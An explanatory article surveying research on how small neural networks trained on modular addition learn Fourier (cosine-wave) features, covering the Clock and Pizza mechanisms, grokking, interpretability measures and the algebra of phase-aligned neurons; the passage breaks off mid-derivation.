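# Fourier features in networks trained on modular arithmetic: what is observed and what is proven

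## Modular addition and its Fourier frequencies

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. For a general modulus p, we add the residues 0, 1, …, p − 1, where each residue stands for every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. The full addition table has p² entries, or 49 for p = 7 and 9,409 for p = 97.

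A few lines of ordinary code can solve modular addition, but researchers train neural networks on it because they can list every possible input, inspect every weight and work out what method the network has learned. That method has turned out to be remarkably regular. When one plots a trained neuron's weights against the residues, the points tend to lie on a cosine wave, although neither the data nor the network's design contains any waves. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues traced such waves through a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), and the waves also appear in much simpler networks.

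### The task as a network receives it

The network receives each residue as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in the position of that residue and 0 everywhere else. The vectors for a and b are joined into an input of length 2p, and the correct output is a + b modulo p. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses this setup, as does most of the literature. The encoding contains no information about size or order. The vectors for 3 and 4 are as far apart as the vectors for 3 and 60, so any circular arrangement in the trained weights must come from the sums in the training data.

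The simplest network that can do the job has one layer of hidden neurons:

f(a, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ σ(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))

Here i runs over the hidden neurons. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: uᵢ for the first number, vᵢ for the second and wᵢ for the output. Because the inputs are one-hot, they select one entry from each input list, uᵢ(a) and vᵢ(b). The neuron adds these two entries, applies the activation function σ to the sum, and multiplies the result by each entry of wᵢ. Adding up all the neurons' outputs gives p scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. A network with m hidden neurons has 3mp weights. Some papers call this a two-layer network because it has one layer of input weights and one of output weights.

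Experiments mostly use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Proofs often use the square, σ(x) = x², because it is easier to handle. The network needs a nonlinear activation function. Without one, each answer's score would be the sum of two numbers, one depending only on a and the other only on b. Over the full table, the right answers would then have the same total score as the answers that are one too high, so no choice of weights could make the right answer score highest in every entry.

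He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use one list for both inputs (u = v), so swapping a and b does not change the output. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) keeps the two lists separate, with p = 97 and 256 hidden neurons, and trains on 30% of the table and tests on the rest. Other experiments train on the full table. In nearly all experiments, the weights start random and an optimiser changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability.

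### Residues as waves

Each of the lists u, v and w assigns a number to every residue, and the discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a sum of waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, define it for a prime p > 2. For a list u and a whole number j from 0 to p − 1,

û(j) = Σₐ u(a) e^(−2πija/p)

The size of û(j) measures how strongly u rises and falls in step with a wave that makes j full turns as a runs through the residues. Its square, |û(j)|², is the power at j. The value û(0) is the sum of the list and reflects only a constant shift.

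That leaves p − 1 nonzero values of j, but only half as many different frequencies. At whole numbers a, a wave with p − k turns takes the same values as a wave with k turns:

cos(2π(p − k)a/p) = cos(2πa − 2πka/p) = cos(2πka/p)

Replacing k with p − k leaves the cosine unchanged and only flips the sign of the sine, so k and p − k count as one frequency. Since p is odd, no nonzero k is its own partner, and the p − 1 nonzero values of k form (p − 1)/2 pairs. Each frequency gives one cosine and one sine, so with the constant there are p functions in total, as many as there are entries in the list. Every list of p real numbers is therefore a constant plus (p − 1)/2 waves of the form A cos(2πka/p + φ), with one amplitude A and one phase φ (a sideways shift) for each frequency k.

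There are 11 frequencies when p = 23 and 48 when p = 97. When p = 3 there is only one, so any list of three numbers is a single wave once its average is subtracted, regardless of training. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, points out that 5 is the first prime for which finding a single-frequency neuron is informative.

The count above holds for any odd modulus. If the modulus is also prime, every nonzero frequency gives the residue 0 a value that no other residue shares. This can fail when the modulus is composite. With modulus 6 and k = 2, for example, the wave has the same height and slope at 0 and at 3.

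### Why waves suit the task

Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, list several ways to do the clock sum: count up hour by hour, add and then subtract 12, recall the answer from memory, or picture the hour hand turning. Waves carry out the last of these. Put the residue a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding two residues then adds their angles. If the ordinary sum passes p, the extra p amounts to k full turns, which leave the point where it was, so the circle takes care of the wrapping. To test a candidate answer c, turn back by the angle 2πkc/p and take the cosine of what is left:

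cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. When p is prime, it is less than 1 for every other c, for any nonzero frequency k. The cosine of a sum expands into products, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a nonlinear activation function can provide products. For example, squaring s + t produces the term 2st.

Suppose p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer mod 7 is 2. The table below gives each candidate's score from each of the three frequencies, and then the total. Candidates 1 and 3 are one step from the right answer, 0 and 4 are two steps away, and 5 and 6 are three steps away.

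| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to identify the correct answer, but the margin is small, with the correct answer scoring 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.62. Using a different frequency only changes which pair of wrong answers scores 0.62. Adding frequencies widens the margin because all the waves peak at the correct answer, while their next-highest values fall on different wrong answers. With any two of the three frequencies, the correct answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.40. With all three, the scores are 3 and −0.5. The margin per wave therefore rises from 0.38 with one frequency to 0.80 with two and 1.17 with three.

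The uniform −0.5 found for p = 7 follows from a general rule that He and colleagues give in a post about their paper. The sum of cos(2πkz/p) over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 when z = 0 and −1/2 for every other residue z. When z is not 0, the p points at angles 2πkz/p for k = 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines sum to 0. The k = 0 term is 1, so the remaining terms sum to −1. These terms come in equal pairs, k and p − k, so taking one from each pair gives −1/2. When all frequencies are present at equal strength, the scores therefore form a single spike at the right answer, p/2 above a flat floor. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, builds his explicit solution of the task on this spike.

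The benefit of using many frequencies grows quickly with the modulus. At p = 97, a wave of frequency 1 and height 1 puts the right answer ahead by only 0.0021, so a lead of 1 requires a height of about 477. With all 48 frequencies, a height of about 0.02 for each wave is enough. Spreading neurons over many frequencies therefore helps a network that has to keep its weights small. He and colleagues tested this by comparing networks with the same number of neurons, and found the largest gap between right and wrong scores when the neurons covered every frequency with evenly spread phases. The scores in the table are ideal, however, because they leave out the unwanted terms that the neurons of an actual network also produce and that have to cancel.

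### How to measure whether a neuron has one frequency

A single-frequency neuron is one whose three weight lists are each, apart from a constant, a cosine of the same frequency. Trained weights fit this definition only approximately, so researchers measure how close they come, commonly in one of two ways.

The more direct measure is the largest share of Fourier power, which is the power at the strongest frequency divided by the total over all frequencies. Morwani and colleagues compute it for a neuron's input weights, and it equals 1 for a pure wave. Memana uses a stricter version, which subtracts the average from each of u, v and w and then pools their power before taking the share. If u and v were pure waves at frequency 1 and w an equally strong pure wave at frequency 2, each would have a share of 1, but the pooled share would be 2/3.

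The opposite extreme is a spike, a list with one value at a single residue and another value everywhere else. Memana calculates that once the average is removed, a spike's power spreads equally over all frequencies, so each has a share of 2/(p − 1), or about 0.02 for p = 97.

The second measure is the inverse participation ratio, or IPR, which Gromov took over from the physics of localisation. It squares the power of each Fourier coefficient, adds up the squares and divides by the square of the total power:

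IPR = Σⱼ |û(j)|⁴ / (Σⱼ |û(j)|²)²

If we combine the power at k and p − k into one share, the IPR is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 for a pure wave and 2/(p − 1) for a spike. Unlike the largest share, the IPR also depends on how the rest of the power is distributed. Suppose a neuron has half its power at one frequency. If the other half is at a second frequency, the IPR is 0.5. If the other half is spread evenly over ten other frequencies, the IPR is 0.275, although the largest share is still 0.5.

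An IPR value depends on what counts as one coefficient. A pure cosine divides its power equally between û(k) and û(p − k), so its IPR is only 0.5 if these are counted separately. If sine and cosine have separate coefficients, the IPR is between 0.5 and 1, depending on the phase. Gromov plots the value for exact cosine weights beside his measured curve, which is a safer comparison than 1. He averages the IPR over the neurons of a layer. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) applies it to both input and output weights before averaging. An average can hide a minority of neurons with mixed frequencies.

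### Margin, weight decay and grokking

Explanations of why the waves appear use three more terms, the first of which is the margin. For one pair (a, b), the margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones. For a whole data set, it is the smallest of these differences. In the example with seven residues, the margin was 0.38 with one wave and 3.5 with three. Doubling every weight multiplies the scores, and therefore the margin, by four with ReLU and by eight with the square, without making the network any better. Morwani and colleagues therefore use the normalised margin, which is the margin after scaling the weights to a total size of 1.

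Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, in addition to the update from the loss. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* uses a decay of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, which together shrink every weight by a thousandth per step. Weights that do nothing to reduce the loss shrink toward zero. Adding a penalty on weight size to the loss has a similar effect, and theorems usually use this version.

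Grokking is a sharp rise in accuracy on held-out data long after accuracy on the training data has peaked. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered and named the effect while training small transformers on tables of this kind. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but it made very little progress on the other half before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get that half right. In an experiment on combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the residues arranged in a ring, an early hint of the waves.

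Weight decay speeds up grokking but is not necessary for it. Gromov obtained grokking in a one-hidden-layer network trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports weaker forms of grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. He et al. divide the process into three stages: the network first memorises the training sums, then weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies from each neuron and test accuracy jumps, and a slow clean-up follows.

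The Fourier features do not depend on grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares a network that grokked modular addition with one that learned it without delayed generalization, and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) shows single-frequency neurons in both. Edelman and colleagues also find the features when they train on the full addition table, where grokking cannot occur because no sums are held out.

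### Other weights that solve the task

Cosine weights are sufficient to solve modular addition. Gromov wrote down an explicit set for the squared activation. For ReLU, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron is given any nonzero frequency, two random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

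But a ReLU network can also store the table outright, with one neuron for each pair (a, b). The neuron's first input list is ½ at a and −1 everywhere else, its second is ½ at b and −1 everywhere else, and its output list is 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. The inputs sum to ½ + ½ = 1 for the neuron's own pair. For every other pair they sum to −½ or −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A network with p² such neurons gets the whole table right, and all its weight lists are spikes, with their power spread evenly over every frequency. Morwani and colleagues also construct weights for the squared activation that fit every entry of the table without favouring any frequency.

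Testing on held-out sums would reveal a network that had stored only the training half of the addition table. But a network that stored the full table and one that computes sums with cosines would both make no mistakes, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The remaining questions are why training from random weights so often produces the cosine network, and under what conditions cosine weights are the best possible ones.

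## What experiments found inside trained networks

A network that computes with cosines can have the same accuracy as one that stores a table, so researchers examine the weights and neuron outputs of trained networks. They fit a formula to these, then test it by deleting either the parts of the network that the formula describes or everything else, and measuring the loss again.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

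In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. It reads three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and an embedding matrix turns each into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads combine information about a and b at the position of the equals sign, each in different proportions. The result feeds into 512 ReLU neurons, and the weights after them turn their outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, with a weight decay of 1. It soon fitted the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes over them it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

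Nanda and colleagues then took the Fourier transform of the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores contained the same five. A matrix built from ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies, matched these weights with an error below 0.55% of their size.

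Between the embedding and the scores, the network has to turn waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b. The output weights use ten combinations of neurons, one for each cosine and sine. The researchers checked each combination separately and found that a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of its variance. They also fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) to the more than 1.4 million scores (one for each a, b and c), and it explained 95% of their variance.

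Most individual neurons also responded mainly to one frequency. The researchers fitted each neuron's output, over all pairs, with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency. The fit explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). The output weights of these neurons contained only the matching frequency. For example, the 44 neurons fitted by frequency 14 contributed only waves of frequency 14 to the scores.

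The addition formulas for sine and cosine require products of waves, and the attention heads supply some of them. The share of attention a head gives to a, rather than b, is roughly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies this share by the embedded waves, so its output contains products. Two heads supply products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns at frequency 42, which cancel, so these heads only amplify the embedded waves. The ReLU neurons must therefore supply the remaining products, but the 2023 analysis did not explain how.

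As in the example with seven residues, the key frequencies together separate answers that a single frequency barely distinguishes. At frequency 14, a candidate eight steps from the right answer scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one less than the modulus, and the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990.

### Testing whether the network uses the waves

A good fit shows that the waves are present, but they could be a by-product. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the trained network uses them by editing it and recomputing its loss.

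| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their one-frequency polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the neurons' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that carry the waves | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep the rest | 5.27 |

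Deleting everything except the waves improved the network, so the deleted part was mostly noise. Deleting the waves instead raised the loss above about 4.73, the loss of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other single frequency did not raise it.

Four more networks, trained from other random starts, each had three or four key frequencies, and the set was different every time. When the researchers removed these frequencies, the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11. Networks with two layers, with moduli 53 and 109, and with other fractions of the table as training data gave broadly similar results, though the fit was looser in some. A network trained on 80% of the table had only two key frequencies, and the sum of cosines explained 63.9% of the variance in its scores. The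 pattern was even less clear in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. At a dropout rate of 20%, they had eight or nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

Later work repeats such tests in other settings. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the same kind of waves in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and links them to accuracy by altering the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) keeps or removes frequencies at p = 31, in networks trained with different learning rules. As a control, it does the same with randomly chosen frequencies, using 20 draws for each network. Without this control, a fall in accuracy might only mean that any deletion of that size does damage.

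### Tracking the waves during training

Nanda and colleagues used two of their deletions as progress measures, quantities that show a change building up inside the network before test accuracy moves. Restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies kept in the scores, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little harm to a network that relies on memory, but it makes a network that relies on the waves fail even on the training pairs.

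In the main run, excluded loss started to rise after about 1,400 passes over the data, and restricted loss started to fall. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat until about pass 9,400. The cosine solution was therefore forming for about 8,000 passes while test loss barely changed. This is the main evidence for accounts that divide grokking into stages.

These measures are easier to use in hindsight, because one needs the finished network to know which frequencies to keep or remove. For excluded loss, a suggested workaround is to remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the largest result. Neither measure can predict when test accuracy will jump.

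### The Clock and the Pizza

The method that Nanda and colleagues described multiplies waves together. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the Clock and found a second method, the Pizza, that needs no multiplication. They worked with p = 59 and trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. In both methods the network places each residue a on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. The Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, as in the hour-hand method described earlier, and scores each candidate c by cos ω(a + b − c).

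The Pizza starts from the same two points but takes their average:

1. Place a at (cos ωa, sin ωa) and b at (cos ωb, sin ωb).
2. Find the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(ω(a − b)/2) times (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).
3. Double the angle of the midpoint and drop the sign of its length, to get |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| times (cos ω(a + b), sin ω(a + b)).
4. For each candidate c, multiply these two coordinates by cos ωc and sin ωc and add the results, for a score of |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos ω(a + b − c).

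All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on one straight line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Absolute values can replace multiplication in approximately doubling the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t. A ReLU network can compute an absolute value with just two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

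The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints very close to the centre and therefore weak scores. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

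### Telling the two methods apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to always give both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned the task and arranged the residues in circles. The researchers used two measures to tell which method each network followed.

The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares a score's response to small changes in the embedding of a with its response to small changes in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same and the measure is close to 100%. In the Clock, the responses generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the fixed-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

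Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, divided by the score's spread over all pairs. In the Pizza, the difference largely determines the score, so the ratio is low, usually below 0.4. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

Reducing the fixed-attention network's embedding to a single circle lowered its accuracy to 32.8%, with errors concentrated at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

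Zhong and colleagues varied an "attention rate" between 0, where attention is fixed, and 1, where it is ordinary, to see what moves a network between the Pizza and Clock methods. One-layer networks with low rates mostly learned the Pizza and those with high rates the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening strengthens the linear layers more than the attention, which still supplies only single numbers as weights. After several tries, they trained a network of width 1,024 that learned the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth activation function of similar shape, made little difference.

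Clean circles were less common than these comparisons suggest. Only 34.31% of the fully accurate one-layer transformers had them, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. But the test is strict. It finds the largest share of Fourier power held by a single frequency in each of the embedding's four main directions, and these shares must average at least 99.5%. An embedding that mixes two frequencies in one direction fails, so these percentages do not measure how many networks have Fourier features. Some of the networks that failed had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional loops, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

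How much the Clock and the Pizza differ is open to debate. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that both carry out the same calculation and that the architecture affects only the intermediate steps. In this calculation, a pair of residues gives two angles, which together mark a point on a torus (the surface of a ring), and addition maps this point to a single angle on a circle. The measurements above are compatible with this hypothesis, since they detect differences in the intermediate steps.

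### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues had run the network on every input and confirmed that its neurons double the angle, but this did not show how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave an explanation in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained fixed-attention transformers with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 59, and examined one closely. Its key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most of its neurons, one frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the ReLU's input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. A neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase.

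This doubling of the phase is what doubles the angle. Let s = ω(a + b)/2 be the angle of the midpoint. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with input phase φ produces ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and multiplies it by cos(ωc + 2φ) when it contributes to the score of c. If there are many neurons, with phases all around the circle, their sum is close to an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos ω(a + b − c)

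We can check this by substituting θ = s + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − ω(a + b − c)), because 2s = ω(a + b). Expanding it gives a cosine term and a sine term, and the sine term integrates to zero over a full turn. This leaves cos ω(a + b − c) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which is ⅔.

A standard way to estimate an integral is to add up the areas of thin rectangles under the curve. Yip and colleagues interpret each neuron as one of these rectangles. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width. For the four key frequencies, the sum over the neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%.

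They also derived an upper limit on this error directly from the weights, without running the network on every pair. The guaranteed limits, between 48% and 70%, are much looser than the measured errors because the derivation assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Still, any limit below 100% means the explanation captures part of what the neurons do for every input.

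One network with fixed attention was expected to follow the Pizza, but the Clock formula described its scores better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The cause was a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which adds a term to the scores proportional to −cos ω(a − b) cos ω(a + b − c). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the Pizza's score vanishes, but cos ω(a − b) is −1, so the extra term raises the right answer's score. The combined score depends much less on a − b than the Pizza's score alone, so it resembles the Clock's.

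Zhong and colleagues had also seen extra circles at twice the main frequencies, but found that they mattered little by the end of training and suspected that weight decay had pruned them. Their weight decay was 2, against 0.01 in the 2024 experiments, which may explain the difference. A formula can fit a network's scores very well and still give the wrong account of how the network computed them.

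The integration account holds for most networks of this type but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights shared the same main frequency, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had a mismatch. In 78 of those 100, the output phase closely followed twice the input phase at every key frequency. The integration error was below 10% in 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

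The phases were less regular than in the picture of neat rectangles. The researchers counted a network's phases as roughly even if the average gap between neighbours exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 of the 100 networks passed. Phases drawn independently at random have an average gap about equal to the standard deviation, so this result fits random scatter around the circle better than equal spacing.

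### One-hidden-layer networks trained on the full table

The networks so far have embeddings and attention, and most learned from only part of the table. In a simpler setup, He and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and no embeddings or attention, on all 529 pairs modulo 23. Each neuron applied the same weights to both inputs, so it had a single input phase.

All 512 neurons became single-frequency neurons, and cosine curves fitted their weights almost perfectly. All 11 possible frequencies appeared, with an average of about 46 neurons each. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, which is phase alignment for a neuron whose two input phases are equal. Within each frequency, the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. When the researchers multiplied the phases by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and averaged the cosines and sines of the results,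 every average was close to zero. The neurons also had nearly equal weight sizes.

He and colleagues report that the pattern does not depend on p, provided that the network is wide enough and training goes well. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds nearly the same pattern on the full table of a generalised form of modular addition, again with one frequency per neuron and nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency. Most of the transformers use only a few frequencies, a contrast that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) lists among the differences between architectures that earlier studies had left unreconciled.

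### Swapping the activation function after training

He and colleagues also took the finished network, replaced ReLU with other functions, and tested it again without changing any weights.

| Activation at test time | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as in training | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value of x | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
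| eˣ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.891 |

With 23 possible answers, random guessing would be right about 4.3% of the time, so the network can no longer add with x or x³. The functions that preserve its ability to add all have an even part, one that takes the same value at x and −x. The absolute value and the even powers are entirely even. ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 has the even part |x|/2, and eˣ has the even part (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2.

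The reason is the doubled output phase. For a given pair, a neuron's input is proportional to cos(s + φ), and its contribution to the score of c is multiplied by cos(ωc + 2φ). When the phases φ cover the whole circle evenly, the sum over neurons keeps only the part of the activation's output that also oscillates twice as φ makes one turn. Squaring produces such a part, since cos² t = ½ + ½ cos 2t, and so do the higher even powers. Cubing does not, since cos³ t = ¾ cos t + ¼ cos 3t, and neither does the identity function x, which gives only cos t. The cos t and cos 3t terms cancel across the neurons. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, and its x/2 term cancels in the same way, so this network adds using the absolute value.

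The test used a single set of weights, learned with ReLU, so it does not show what a network would learn if it trained with x⁴ or x³ from the start. A network trained with x³ might well find different weights. For example, (x + 1)³ contains the term 3x², so adding a constant to the input weights would give the network an even term. Similarly, the good result for x⁴ does not show that training with x⁴ would produce single-frequency neurons.

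### From finished networks to causes

The deletions are strong evidence that these networks use their waves, but the networks are small and nearly all do a single task. *Assign and Add* (2026) is one of the few exceptions. It examines a model trained to combine variable assignment with modular addition, and shows a second-layer neuron whose input closely matches Gromov's formula at frequency 11. This suggests that the same mechanism can form as part of a larger computation, although a match in one neuron is limited evidence.

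Inspecting trained networks also leaves open why training produces the waves. Yip and colleagues found that the key frequencies across their 151 networks were spread roughly evenly over all possible values. This is unsurprising, because multiplying every residue by the same nonzero number m, modulo a prime p, keeps correct sums correct but turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency mk. A suitable m can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so the full addition table does not distinguish between them. The frequencies a network ends up with must therefore depend on its random starting weights and, if it was trained on a random subset of the pairs, on which pairs were chosen.

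The symmetry does not explain why a neuron would settle on one frequency instead of keeping a mixture. Memana gives a counterexample in which a network with a single ReLU neuron trains on the full table without weight decay and does not settle on one frequency. The networks in this section had hundreds of neurons and usually weight decay. Because they differ from the counterexample in more than one respect, we cannot tell from their finished weights which of these conditions matters.

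## How single-frequency neurons combine to give the right answer

A group of single-frequency neurons can add two numbers if their phases are right, though one alone can't. The algebra below mostly uses the squared activation, which He and colleagues substituted for ReLU in their trained network without losing accuracy.

### One neuron

Write ω for 2πk/p, as before, and take a neuron that applies the same weights to both inputs. It has one input phase φ, and phase alignment makes its output phase 2φ. If all its waves have height 1, it adds this amount to the score of candidate c:

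(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² cos(ωc + 2φ)

The squared factor depends only on the inputs and is never negative, and the last factor depends only on c. The neuron therefore ranks the candidates in the same order for every sum, and the inputs change only the size of its contribution. For example, with k = 1 and φ = 0, it always gives its highest score to c = 0.

To find the useful part of this output, we rewrite the sum of the two cosines as 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ). Squaring this and multiplying by cos(ωc + 2φ) gives the expansion that He and colleagues start from:

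cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos ω(a + b − c) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the wanted wave, which peaks at the right answer. The other two terms are unwanted. The larger one, 2 cos(ωc + 2φ), is the neuron's fixed ranking of the candidates and has twice the amplitude of the wanted wave.

The factor in front, cos²(πk(a − b)/p), weakens the signal for some pairs. It equals 1 when a = b and is close to 0 when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. For p = 7 and k = 1, it is 0.81 when a and b are one step apart, 0.39 at two steps, and 0.05 at three. The Pizza method has the same weakness, but its factor is the absolute value of the cosine instead of its square.

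### Several neurons with one frequency

The wanted wave does not contain φ, so all neurons of a given frequency produce the same wave, and their sum grows as neurons are added. The unwanted terms contain 2φ and 4φ. They cancel if the cosines and sines of 2φ and of 4φ each sum to 0 across these neurons.

Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to cancel the unwanted terms. Doubling the phases gives 0°, 240° and 120°, and quadrupling them gives 0°, 120° and 240°, so the terms that depend on them cancel in both cases. Four neurons with phases 90° apart would fail because quadrupling turns all four phases into 0°, so the terms that depend on the quadrupled phases add up instead of cancelling.

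The table shows what the three neurons compute for p = 7, k = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, where the right answer is 3.

| Candidate | φ = 0° | φ = 120° | φ = 240° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −1.48 | −0.87 | −2.19 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.08 | −1.73 | −0.54 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 2.83 | −1.28 | 1.52 |
| 3 (right) | −0.14 | 2.45 | 0.13 | 2.44 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −2.17 | 1.67 | −0.54 |
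| 6 | 0.10 | −2.93 | 0.64 | −2.19 |

The three neurons give their highest scores to 0, 2 and 5, but the sum of their scores is highest at 3, the right answer. He et al. compare the process to a majority vote, but the comparison is loose because none of the neurons in this example ranks 3 first.

They also measured how the spread of phases affects the loss, using hand-built networks with 128 neurons, all frequencies and weights of a fixed size. The loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the phases covered the whole circle. It was 4.82 when they covered only the range from 0 to 0.4π, which is worse than giving all 23 answers equal probability (3.14). A range of 1.2π gave a lower loss (1.2 × 10⁻⁹) than the wider range of 1.6π (3.5 × 10⁻⁷). The doubling of the phases can explain this. The 2φ terms already cancel when the phases are spread evenly over half a circle, and over wider ranges they cancel only partly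 until the phases cover the full circle. With evenly spread phases, about 16% of the 2φ term is left over at 1.2π and about 19% at 1.6π.

### All frequencies together

Suppose a frequency has N neurons with balanced phases, and each neuron's output has the same strength A. Their total is AN cos²(ω(a − b)/2) cos ω(a + b − c). The product of cosines can again be written as a sum:

AN × [½ cos ω(a + b − c) + ¼ cos ω(2a − c) + ¼ cos ω(2b − c)]

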